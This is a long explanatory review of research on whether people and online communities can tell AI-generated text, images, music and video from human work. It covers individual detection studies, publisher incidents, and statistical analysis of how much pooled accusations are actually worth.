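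Choosing between two discussions is easier than judging one alone, as a real forum user must, because the reader only has to decide which of the two seems more human. Under the standard model of such choices in psychology, 61% accuracy with pairs corresponds to about 58% with single discussions when half of them are AI.

The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier to judge, but length had no significant overall effect. Accuracy peaked at eight comments and fell close to chance at sixteen, possibly because participants lost concentration.

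Bouleimen and colleagues also asked people how they had recognised the AI discussions, and analysed the answers of the 58 who got at least 80% right. Nearly half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour. Others mentioned formality, excessive agreement and too much explanation. Some thought the AI comments were longer, although the researchers had instructed the models to match the human word counts.

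These 58 people may not have been unusually skilled. Each participant judged only about six pairs, so even if all 203 had the same 61% chance of being right on each pair, about 50 would have scored that high by luck. Their cues are plausible but may largely reflect the opinions of average judges.

In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people two threads with five replies each and asked them to mark the replies that came from bots. Participants' accuracy was only 42%. The replies came from an earlier experiment in which 36 people debated with bots running on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

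The 42% score is hard to compare with the usual chance level of 50%, because bots had written 85% of the replies in the source data. If the survey had the same mix, a participant would have scored about 15% by calling every reply human and about 85% by calling every reply a bot's. Participants leaned towards "human", which lowered their scores. The human replies may also have sounded artificial, since the people in the earlier experiment had to play assigned characters, as the bots did.

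Few participants showed any sign of exceptional skill. Fifty-four judged all five replies in one of their threads correctly, fewer than the roughly 66 expected if everyone had guessed at random.

### Tests from 2026

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 and concluded that people generally do not beat chance reliably. Of 24 results for text, only two had a margin of error entirely above 50%. That count understates what readers can do, because Ramos calculated the margins from the number of raters and ignored how many items each had judged. In one study, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two raters, Ramos's margin of error would include 50% even if both had perfect scores, but two raters are also too few to show how well other readers would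 do.

One of the two clear successes was a study in which 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified who wrote stories 66% of the time. In the other, 21 women chatted with a person and with an AI. Their accuracy was 85% when researchers had warned them that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% without a warning. The sample is very small, but the difference matters because audiences usually get no warning.

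Text that a person drafts and a model then improves seems to be especially hard to recognise. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Google model, Gemma 3, refine six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each of the 214 participants saw one original and three altered posts, never two versions of the same post. They correctly judged 67% of the originals and 43% of the altered posts, or 49% overall.

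As in the bot survey, overall accuracy depends on the mix of original and altered posts. With equal numbers of each, the same rates would give 55%. But the judgements were weak evidence. If participants flagged 43% of altered posts and 33% of originals, a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise the probability that a post was altered from 10% to about 13%. More detailed instructions to the model made the alterations easier to spot, even when the instructions included a request not to sound like AI.

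In a Lancaster University quiz, players read 15 hotel reviews and label each one human or AI. *Text editions* (2026) reports an average score of 64.8% across 7,066 attempts by July 20, 2026, up from 60.7% across 589 attempts in February. Most of the new players arrived after *The Guardian* featured the quiz, so the rise may reflect a change in who played rather than the public getting better at the task. All the players chose to take part, some as part of their training.

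The spread of scores suggests that players differ in skill. If everyone had the same 64.8% chance of getting each review right, the variance of scores out of 15 would be about 3.4, but it was 5.0. Differences in skill could explain the excess if players' true accuracy was typically about nine percentage points above or below the average. Some players would then be clearly better than others, though few would be as good as Russell and colleagues' experts.

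### Fiction

For *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 905 adults read a human-written story and a ChatGPT story and guess where each came from. The participants did no better than chance. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI tended to do better, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about literature did not.

In August 2025 the fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a public test with eight stories of about 350 words, four by professional authors and four by AI. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports 964 voters. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, the AI stories came from ChatGPT 5 and readers correctly identified the source of three of the eight. The test was small despite the number of voters, because it used only eight stories. If the score of three comes from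 a pooled vote, as PC Gamer's description suggests, guessing by coin flip would get three or fewer right 36% of the time.

Lawrence (2025) wrote that AI does best at very short fiction and starts to fail as the work gets longer. *StoryScope* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compares human stories with stories that five models wrote from the same prompts, and describes each by its narrative choices instead of its wording. A classifier could still separate human from AI stories very well after the researchers had edited the stories for style. Narrative choices can therefore help identify AI stories, but it took software and more than 60,000 stories to find the patterns, and a reader of one novel may not notice them.

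Trained readers may judge prose more accurately by its style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares general readers with readers who have graduate training in creative writing, using excerpts of up to 450 words. The trained readers marked down prose that sounded like AI, while the general readers did not. Further training a model on a particular author's books removed most of the stylistic signs of AI from its output, which would leave both groups without their usual cues.

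### What separates good judges from poor ones

The best-supported explanation for why some readers detect AI text better than others is that they use AI in their own writing. This experience distinguished the strong annotators from the weak ones in the study by Russell and colleagues, and it is consistent with the Villanova finding about knowledge of AI. People who draft and edit with a chatbot see a lot of text they know it produced, so they learn to recognize its patterns. But neither study randomly assigned people to use chatbots, so good judges of prose may simply be more likely to take up editing work that involves AI.

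An experiment by Milička and colleagues gives more direct evidence that people can learn to recognize AI text. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one from a Czech text collection and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. A random half found out after each pair whether they had been right, and the rest found out only at the end. Those who got immediate feedback became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. In the other group, people made the most errors when they felt most confident.

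The participants began with mistaken ideas, such as the belief that AI text would be stylistically rigid, and feedback gave them a chance to correct them. Readers outside a laboratory rarely get such feedback. Most accusations of AI use end in denial or silence, so a person can accuse writers for years without learning how often the accusations were wrong.

Professional knowledge of a subject or genre helps less than one might expect. In the studies in Ramos's review that used application statements, essays and academic manuscripts, judges averaged 58% accuracy, although many of them read such documents for a living. Milička and colleagues describe a study of teachers who judged English learners' essays. Experienced teachers did slightly better than novices with good essays but could not classify weak ones, apparently because they did not expect an AI to write badly, although a student can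 ask it to.

Longer texts may be easier to judge because they give the writer more chances to repeat a habit, but the evidence is mixed. The best results come from articles of several hundred words, but those tests also had the best judges, and the Reddit experiment found no clear benefit from length. Fatigue may cancel some of the gain. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that accuracy with news fragments rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30. That finding needs caution because about 98% of the fragments came from models, and the reported totals work out at about two judgements per participant, although the paper also says that everyone judged at least five.

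Genre affects how hard AI prose is to detect and which cues are informative. The absence of slang is suspicious on Reddit, where slang is expected, but not in *Scientific American*. A reader who has learned to recognise AI in one setting may therefore make more false accusations in another.

### Whether skill keeps pace with new models

OpenAI released o1 while Russell and colleagues were running their experiments, so they could test the five experts on a kind of model new to them. Four of the experts still caught at least 90% of o1-pro's articles. The experts also began paying more attention to signs of a human author, such as the repeated use of "says" where a model would vary the verb with "notes" or "explains". Their confidence fell, which was reasonable because the task had become harder.

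The fifth expert had caught 87–100% of the AI articles in the first three batches. The figure fell to 17% with o1-pro and to zero with the articles written to avoid known clues. Like the participants in the Jakesch experiments, this expert had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them often. Nobody could have predicted this failure from the expert's earlier results, and the expert had no way of discovering it because the researchers gave no feedback.

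One expert who relied heavily on words typical of ChatGPT did worse with articles by Claude, another company's model, catching only 80% of them and wrongly flagging 30% of the human articles in the same batch. Three other experts who had never used Claude each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles. Skill seems to transfer better between models when a reader uses several kinds of cue rather than depending on one model's vocabulary.

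So most of these experienced readers kept up with one new generation of models. The newest model they judged dates from late 2024, and the later tests with newer models used mostly ordinary readers, who were poor judges to begin with. A reader's past success with older chatbots is therefore weak evidence that the same reader's accusation in late 2026 is correct, unless the reader has since judged text from current models and learned which answers were right.

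## How fans and artists judge images, music and video

In late 2026 some artists could still recognise AI-generated pictures that professionals had accepted. That November the publisher Tor withdrew the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, a forthcoming novel by the writing team Ilona Andrews. Tor stated that neither it nor the writers had known that generative AI was used in the artwork. In *Generative AI on This Crown's Cover*, Andrews (2026) credits two artists, Markova and Zakuga Art, whose Instagram comments alerted the writers after the cover came out. The writers then asked Tor for proof that a person had made the cover.

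Tor confirmed that AI was involved but did not say what evidence had convinced it or how much of the picture came from a model. Andrews did not name the cover artist and asked readers not to attack that person online.

Tor had taken precautions. Its contracts with artists and with the authors forbid AI, and its art department had received a sketch. Andrews recalls that it "looked like a typical cover sketch".

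### What artists look for in a picture

Image generators often make errors that have no close equivalent in prose, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers, lettering that spells nothing, and shadows that don't match the light. Once someone points out a sixth finger, anyone can verify it, just as anyone can recognize a chatbot reply left in a text. But people also draw bad hands and faulty perspective, so these errors are much weaker evidence of AI than a leftover reply.

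Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) describes a Northwestern University study that sorted the faults in AI-generated photographs into types. Viewers found anatomical errors, such as unrealistic body proportions, the easiest to spot. They had the most trouble noticing objects used in implausible ways, such as a sandwich held sideways.

Artists can also ask whether a person could have made the picture with the materials it appears to use. For *Organic or Diffused* (2024), Ha, Passananti and colleagues took the six AI images that professional artists had most often mistaken for human work and showed them to 13 other professional artists who had experience of spotting AI images. In a supposed sketch, the 13 noticed lines that matched neither pencil nor charcoal. In a supposed watercolour, they found white marks on top of dark ones, which a painter can't produce because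 watercolour is transparent. A viewer who has never used watercolour would have no reason to find the white marks odd.

Knowledge of technique can also mislead. One human painting in the study showed a moonlit bedroom with the shadow of a window latch slightly out of place. Some experts took this for an AI error, then attributed it to the painter's inattention after learning that a person had made the work.

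Fans who know an artist's earlier work can look for a sudden change in technique. Such a change is a reason to look closer, though artists also change style by choice or at a client's request. Viewers in the image tests described below were not given an artist's earlier work for comparison, so the results may understate how well a devoted follower can detect AI use.

### Sketches and layered files

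Digital painters usually work in layers, with the line drawing on one and the background on another, and the project file keeps them separate. An image generator normally produces one flat picture, so a layered project file can help show that a person painted the work.

A sketch is weaker evidence, because a model can generate one and an artist can trace one from a generated picture. Andrews used to ask for sketches and note whether an artist could make revisions, but now intends to request project files for all commissioned work, including from familiar artists. "We have to vet every individual painting," Andrews wrote, calling this insulting to the artists.

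Layers in a project file do not rule out AI either, since an artist can paint over a generated image. Ha and colleagues included 40 such hybrids in their study, and both people and software frequently labelled them AI. A hybrid's project file would contain real brushwork, so whoever checks it also has to see how the picture began.

### How well ordinary viewers do

In Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz, players see 15 images and decide which are real. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from some 12,500 people who played in early August 2024. The game drew at random from 350 real images and around 700 that were wholly or partly AI-generated. Players caught 63% of the AI images and were right 62% of the time overall, which implies they mistook about 40% of the real ones for AI. A player who called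 every image AI would have scored about 68%.

Only three images in the collection fooled more than 80% of players, and all three were real photographs. The lowest score, 12.6% correct, was for a picture of American troops in Afghanistan in which a fast shutter had frozen the helicopter's rotor blades. Roca and colleagues think people have come to associate AI with unusual light and a polished, studio-like finish. If so, people would be more likely to suspect a skilled photographer than someone who uses AI to make deliberately amateurish snapshots.

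Players also recognised fewer than half of the photographs in which a model had replaced a single object. Partial AI involvement was harder to detect, as it is in human drafts that a model has polished.

People did better in the Northwestern study, in which more than 50,000 participants judged 149 real photographs and 450 AI images that the researchers had picked as the most realistic of 3,000. Participants correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones. They caught 72% of the AI images after one second, 77% after five seconds and 80% after ten. Accuracy was much higher in a second experiment, which used images that nobody had selected for realism. Hand-picking had also made AI poems harder to detect.

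At the other extreme, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 users were 54% accurate at telling real photographs from deliberately difficult images made with the image generator Midjourney. Users took an average of 7.3 seconds per image and improved little with repeated attempts. Accuracy depends so much on which images researchers choose that no single figure describes the public's ability to spot AI images.

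All three tests mostly used photographs. For paintings and illustrations, the largest set of answers comes from a quiz that the blog *Astral Codex Ten* ran in autumn 2024. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed 11,123 people's responses to 24 human works and 26 AI-generated ones. The organiser had left out AI images with obvious defects such as malformed hands. People correctly identified 58% of the AI works and mistook 37% of the human ones for AI.

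### Artists compared with laypeople

Ha and colleagues gave the same test to 177 crowdworkers (none of them full-time artists), 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media, and the 13 experts. The images covered seven styles, from anime to oil painting, and came from 53 human artists and five AI generators. Each person judged 20 images, and the researchers ignored "not sure" answers.

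The table puts these results beside the others.

| Study | Judges | AI images caught | Human images wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | Quiz players | 63% | about 40% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Kellogg Insight | Online volunteers | 76% | 26% | 2.9 | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | Blog readers | 58% | 37% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Ha and colleagues | Crowdworkers | 59% | 41% | 1.5 | 14% |
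| Ha and colleagues | Professional artists | 75% | 24% | 3.2 | 26% |
| Ha and colleagues | Expert artists | 85% | 21% | 4.1 | 31% |

Only the last three rows are directly comparable, because those groups judged images from the same collection. The professional artists made far fewer errors of both kinds than the crowdworkers. They were right about 82% of fantasy images but only 66% of oil and acrylic paintings, so a fantasy novel's cover was the kind of image they judged relatively well. The experts did better still, but their error rates are rough because 13 people judging 20 images each made at most 260 judgements.

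In the study by Russell and colleagues, expert readers caught an average of 86% of AI articles. The expert artists caught about the same share of AI pictures, but they wrongly flagged 21% of human pictures, while the readers wrongly flagged about 6% of human articles. An expert's unsupported opinion about a picture therefore deserves less confidence than one about an article, at least on these two tests.

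Artistic knowledge gave a smaller advantage in the blog quiz. Respondents who called art their job or greatest passion were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for those with no familiarity with art. The quiz contained few of the errors that artists look for, and people can be passionate about art without being able to paint. Experience with AI seems to help people detect AI images, as it does with prose. In the quiz, people who regularly made or critiqued AI images scored 64.9%, compared with 58.1% for those with no familiarity with AI art. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), participants with more experience of viewing and creating AI images also tended to detect them better.

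Artists' expertise may not help right away with a new generator. Adobe's Firefly was the newest of the five generators in Ha and colleagues' study, and the experts caught 65% of its images, compared with at least 87% for each of the other four. Ha and colleagues still expect artists' methods to remain effective as models improve, because knowledge of materials is hard to learn from finished pictures. The Tor case fits that prediction, but it is one success, and nobody knows how many AI-made covers the same artists had seen and accepted as human work.

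A publisher could also use software such as Hive, a commercial detector that caught 97% of the AI images in the 2024 study and flagged none of the 280 human ones. Hive caught only 79% of AI images treated with Glaze, a tool that artists use to make subtle changes to their work to stop models copying their style. The experts caught 91% of these images but wrongly flagged many more human works than Hive did, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes.

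### Seven illustrations in a Pathfinder book

On November 10, 2026, a Reddit post flagged seven illustrations in *Feybound*, a sourcebook for the tabletop role-playing game Pathfinder, as possible AI art. Entangled Text's *Paizo denies AI art in Feybound after fans flag seven* (2026) reports that the game's publisher, Paizo, said that the artist denied using AI and that its art director supported the artist. Paizo also said its creative contracts exclude AI.

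The accusation remains unsettled. Tor's experience shows that a contract is poor evidence, since its artists had agreed to a similar clause. The art director's support would be stronger evidence if it were based on project files or on having watched the pictures develop.

A viewer with the experts' false positive rate would wrongly flag about six of every 30 human illustrations, so seven suspicious pictures are weaker evidence than they may sound. The fact that one artist made all the flagged work could strengthen the case, because random mistakes would tend to fall on several artists. But one artist's illustrations share a style, and if that style happens to resemble AI art, fans will keep making the same mistake, and seven flags will be little stronger evidence than one.

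### Music

In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos played two AI-generated tracks and one human-made track to 9,000 adults in eight countries. The streaming service Deezer (2025), which commissioned the survey, announced that 97% couldn't tell the difference. O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that this figure includes everyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks.

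Still, only 3% of listeners got all three tracks right, whereas 12.5% would have done so if everyone had guessed by tossing a coin for each track. If listeners' mistakes on the three tracks were independent, they must have been right less than a third of the time about at least one track. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Perhaps many listeners took the old recording for AI, or one of the AI tracks was very convincing. Deezer did not publish results for each track, so the survey gives neither a true positive rate nor a false positive rate. Three tracks would be too few to represent AI music in any case.

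Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They took AI songs that users of the music generator Suno had shared on Reddit, and human songs by independent artists from a collection that predates such generators. The 308 listeners in the analysis each heard four pairs of one AI song and one human song. Half the pairs were random, and the other half combined songs that sounded alike.

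Listeners who picked one song as the AI one were right 53% of the time with the random pairs, which is no better than chance, and 66% with the similar pairs. These rates somewhat overstate how well listeners did, because they exclude the 43% of answers in which the listener said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that it was impossible to tell. Those answers were all wrong or undecided, so listeners correctly identified the AI song in only about 34% of all answers.

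Similar pairs probably help because when two songs share a genre and a sound, the remaining differences are more likely to come from how they were made. A fan who knows a band's earlier records may have a similar advantage when judging a new one, though the experiment did not test this.

In the study's statistical model, listeners who had practised an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly as those with less than a year's practice. Formal musical education showed no benefit. Listeners who knew about AI music services had about 2.4 times the odds of those who didn't, and those who based their choices on vocals and technical aspects of the sound also did better.

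Equally skilled listeners who suspect a song is AI-generated are much more likely to be right where such songs are common. In November 2025, fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of daily uploads to Deezer but only about 0.5% of streams. By July 2026 they were half of new uploads, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. If a skilled listener's flag had a likelihood ratio of 4.1, like the expert artists' flags, then at the 2025 figures it would be correct about 68% of the time for a random upload and about 2% of the time for a random stream.

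A few AI projects find large audiences. Figueiredo and colleagues cite The Velvet Sundown, which releases only AI-generated music, as an example of a project with millions of streams. These figures do not by themselves show that listeners were fooled, since some may have known the music was AI-generated and played it out of curiosity.

### Video

There is less evidence about video. Roca and colleagues cite two studies, from 2021 and 2023, in which people identified deepfakes with close to 60% accuracy. Deepfakes are videos in which software has altered or replaced a person's face or voice, so spotting them is a different task from judging a scene generated entirely by a model.

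According to a May 2025 article in Kellogg Insight, fake videos are in many ways easier to spot than fake photographs because there are more chances for contradictions. A coat's buttons, for example, have to stay the same from one moment to the next. Viewers will need to look more closely as the technology improves, according to the article. Because of its date, neither its judgement nor the 60% figure is a good guide to how well people can spot fakes made with the video generators of late 2026.

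### Why specialists catch what publishers miss

A publisher's art department may employ skilled artists too, but it usually checks a cover for things other than AI use, such as whether the picture suits the book. It also has reason to trust an artist who has signed a contract and supplied a sketch. Once the cover is public, many more people examine it, including illustrators who know the usual faults of image generators, and only one person has to notice a problem and say so.

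The same large audience makes false alarms likely. If ten artists with the experts' false positive rate each examined a human-made cover, and their mistakes were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one would think it was AI. A suspicious comment from one artist is therefore mainly a reason to investigate. It is more useful when the artist points to a specific fault that the publisher can check against the project file.

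Liking a picture may also make people less suspicious of it. After the *Astral Codex Ten* quiz, respondents named their favourite picture. Those whose favourite was AI-made had judged it human 68% of the time, compared with 46% for other respondents judging the same pictures. Respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art were the most accurate group overall, at 63.9%, but even they recognised an AI-made favourite as AI only 20% of the time.

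Chen and colleagues could not tell whether liking a picture makes people think a human made it, or whether thinking a human made it makes them like it. Either way, liking a work doesn't make someone a good judge of its origin. An art director presumably likes the cover they chose, as do many of the author's fans. The artists who spotted AI involvement in the Tor cover had relevant expertise, which most fans lack.

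Most people see a cover or hear a song without being asked where it came from. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users did not think they had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people had some. If both figures applied to the same people, at least 31% would have such music without thinking they did. The survey was not limited to Deezer's customers, so the two groups may differ, but many listeners have evidently saved AI songs without suspecting it.

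## Pooling many readers' judgements, in theory and in open forums

In most of the tests described so far, one person's opinion that a text or picture is AI-made was weak evidence. Online, though, dozens of people often make the same accusation at once, which looks much more convincing than a single comment. Its actual strength as evidence depends on how accurate each accuser is and whether they formed their opinions independently.

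### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. He assumed that each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and that members are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. He proved that under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to choose the right answer, and that the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, larger groups do worse.

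For an odd number *n* of readers, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* readers out of *n*. With five readers who are each right 60% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to about 68%.

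| Accuracy of each reader | Majority of 5 | Majority of 21 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.6% | 44% | 38% | 25% |
| 55% | 59% | 68% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 83% | 98% |

The top row uses the accuracy of the poetry readers in Porter and Machery's experiment, and the middle row uses the accuracy of the readers Clark and colleagues trained with examples. If the poetry readers' errors had been independent, a vote among 101 of them would have been wrong about three times out of four.

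Pooling judgements can lower accuracy if readers lean heavily towards one answer, even when each reader is right more than half the time overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) discusses a version of the theorem in which jurors must be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Suppose each reader flags 90% of AI works and 55% of human ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, each reader scores 67.5%. A majority of 101 such readers would flag nearly every AI work but also 84% of the human works, for an overall score of about 58%.

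When both conditions hold, pooling helps a great deal. If each reader catches 60% of AI works and wrongly flags 40% of human ones, and 10% of works involve AI, a single reader's flag is correct 14% of the time. A flag from a majority of 101 independent readers is correct 84% of the time.

Unlike a majority vote, a thread of accusations leaves out most readers who noticed nothing odd, because they seldom comment to say so. If 1% of readers would publicly accuse the author of a human-written story of using AI, a story with 5,000 readers will draw about 50 accusations. Someone who sees only those comments may take them for a consensus. To interpret the number of accusers, one needs to know roughly how many people read the work and how often similar human-made works draw such accusations.

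### Readers who make the same mistakes

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated". They started from assumptions they consider easier to defend and proved a more modest theorem, that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

Readers who never communicate may still not judge independently, because their judgements can have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several such causes, including shared evidence and shared concepts. Two strangers may both have read that em dashes are a sign of ChatGPT, in which case both will probably mistake the work of a human author who likes em dashes for AI writing. People may also run an essay through the same detector, and however many do so, they all report that one program's estimate. After *The New York Times* published the essay by Jonathan Alpert, who denied using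 AI, readers posted screenshots from the detector Pangram.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how to calculate what such agreement is worth. Suppose *n* readers each estimate something, such as the probability that a text involves AI. Their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two readers have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

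σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

For *m* independent readers it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent readers who would be equally informative:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With 100 readers and a correlation of 0.2, *m* is 100/20.8, or about 5.

| Correlation between errors | 10 readers count as | 100 readers count as | 1,000 readers count as |
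|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

*m* never exceeds 1/ρ, however many readers join. So at a correlation of 0.2, ten readers provide most of the information that a thousand would.

There seems to be no published value of ρ for people looking for AI text, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for AI models acting as judges. Nine models from seven developers decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine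 agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost always have been right. People may share fewer errors than language models do, though learning the same signs of AI could make them share more.

Two readers who look for different signs may still make correlated judgements. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled experts who form opinions by weighing cues, and found that the correlation between the cues was central to the correlation between the experts' opinions. In their model, if one reader relies only on vocabulary, another relies only on sentence rhythm, and neither makes careless mistakes, their opinions are exactly as correlated as the two cues. A person who writes formal corporate prose may have both the vocabulary and the rhythm these readers look for, and both readers would then accuse that person. Careless mistakes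 reduce the correlation, but they also make each reader less accurate.

Some works mislead almost everyone, and asking more people then makes a wrong majority verdict more likely. In Microsoft's image quiz, only 12.6% of players correctly judged a real photograph of a helicopter whose rotor blades seemed frozen. A majority vote among nine independent players with that accuracy would be right about 0.3% of the time.

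When some works mislead most readers, a crowd's accuracy is limited however many readers take part. Suppose 70% of works are easy, and individual readers judge these correctly 75% of the time but the misleading ones only 35% of the time. Their average accuracy is 63%. If that figure applied to every work, a majority vote of 101 readers would be right more than 99% of the time by Condorcet's formula. With this mixture, the majority would be right about nearly all of the easy works and almost none of the misleading ones, so its accuracy would be about 70%.

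### Copying earlier verdicts

Forum users usually see what others have written before they comment. This can start an information cascade, in which people set aside their own impressions and repeat earlier verdicts.

Suppose that AI and human authorship are equally likely, that each reader forms a private impression that is right 60% of the time, and that readers announce their verdicts one after another. The first reader announces their own impression. If the second has the same impression and announces it, a third reader with the opposite impression is outnumbered two to one, and so reasonably agrees with the first two. A fourth reader knows that the third would have agreed whatever their impression, so learns nothing from the third verdict and also agrees with the first two. If the first two readers disagree, the process in effect starts again with the next two.

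The cascade begins when a pair of readers agree, and they are right with probability 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. A thread of a hundred verdicts produced this way would therefore be wrong 31% of the time, compared with about 2% for a hundred or so independent readers. It is about as accurate as five independent readers. This can happen even if everyone in the thread is sensible and honest. Because the agreement rests on two impressions, it is easier to overturn than it looks, and a reader who posts one solid piece of evidence ought to change everybody's mind.

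Experiments on other kinds of judgement have found that social influence can make a group's answers worse or better. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) both cite research in which people who saw others' answers gave less varied ones or made more of the same errors, and the group did worse as a result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes one experiment in which a minute of discussion in small groups improved the pooled answer, and another in which social influence made crowds more accurate and less politically polarised.

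One plausible explanation for the difference is that some groups share their reasons while others share only verdicts. People can check a reason, but they can do little with a bare verdict except copy or ignore it. A forum comment that says only "this is obviously AI" gives the next reader nothing to verify, but if the comment points out that the text cites a book that doesn't exist, the reader can look for the book.

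The Wikipedia tags that Morgenstern and colleagues collected are the closest available evidence of such copying among people who look for AI text. Editors who tag a page as AI-generated can give a reason. In December 2025, about 80% of these reasons were features of the text. By September 2026, fewer than 20% were, and more than 80% were references to an outside authority. Since July, most reasons have been references to a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text, usually just a link to it. The three most prolific taggers started doing this first, and other editors followed about two months later.

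Wikipedia also has an essay listing signs of AI writing. Editors add features they have noticed, and others cite the essay when tagging pages. Editors who cite it give their reasons in a narrower vocabulary than those who don't, as one would expect if the list influenced what they noticed.

These links may be a sensible way to save time rather than a sign of blind copying. Editors often investigate a contributor instead of a single page, so one noticeboard discussion may establish that someone used AI on dozens of articles. Even then, dozens of tags would rest on that one discussion. Morgenstern and colleagues did not assess whether the tags were correct, so their data cannot show whether deference to the noticeboard has made tagging better or worse.

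### A forum that records the answers

On RealOrAI, a Reddit forum, members discuss whether images, videos and audio clips are real. Some members post items as challenges and privately send the answer to a moderation bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes the answer with a score for how strongly commenters believed the item was AI-generated. Researchers can therefore use the forum to check pooled judgements made outside a laboratory against known answers.

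Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, analysed the 285 challenges that had both an answer and a score. The forum's verdict was right for 72.3% of them. It correctly flagged 95 of 119 AI items (80%) and wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real ones (33%). AI items were thus about 2.4 times as likely as real ones to be flagged. If 10% of items were AI-generated, about 21% of the forum's flags would be correct.

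This is better than the likelihood ratio of 1.6 for individual players of Microsoft's quiz, but the two groups judged different items, so the difference may have nothing to do with pooling. It is also worse than Condorcet's theorem would suggest. Posts on the forum have drawn an average of about 36 comments, and a majority of 35 independent readers, each with 60% accuracy, would be right about 89% of the time. The comparison is rough because not every comment contains a verdict, but shared errors probably explain part of the gap. Commenters can read one another's arguments before writing their own, and they look for similar things. About 70% of the comments that gave reasons relied on what could be seen or heard in the item.

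The choice of challenges probably matters too, since a member who wants to test the forum has reason to post a real photograph that looks fake, which would raise the number of false accusations. The answers also depend on the members' honesty, and the bot never obtained an answer for nearly two thirds of the challenges.

Over the year Elmas studied, the odds that the forum would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. Its record on AI items improved at a similar rate, though that trend was slightly too weak to rule out chance. Together, the trends suggest that members became readier to say "AI" without becoming better at telling the difference. Because the whole community moved in the same direction, adding members would not have corrected the error.

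Only 4% of the reasoned comments tried to trace an item to its source, for example by finding the original photograph. Such evidence was about four times as common in the discussion summaries that the bot began publishing in February 2026. Discussion may therefore bring out the best evidence even when few people look for it, although the bot, rather than the members, may have made this evidence prominent.

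### Accusations in Amazon reviews

Most people who review books on Amazon, unlike the members of RealOrAI, are not there to look for AI, so their accusations are closer to those of an ordinary audience. In early 2026, Dibia collected 863 critical reviews, of one to three stars, for 78 bestsellers in eight categories. Dibia used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently the reviewer alleged that the book was AI-generated, and counted the reviews that scored 5 or more.

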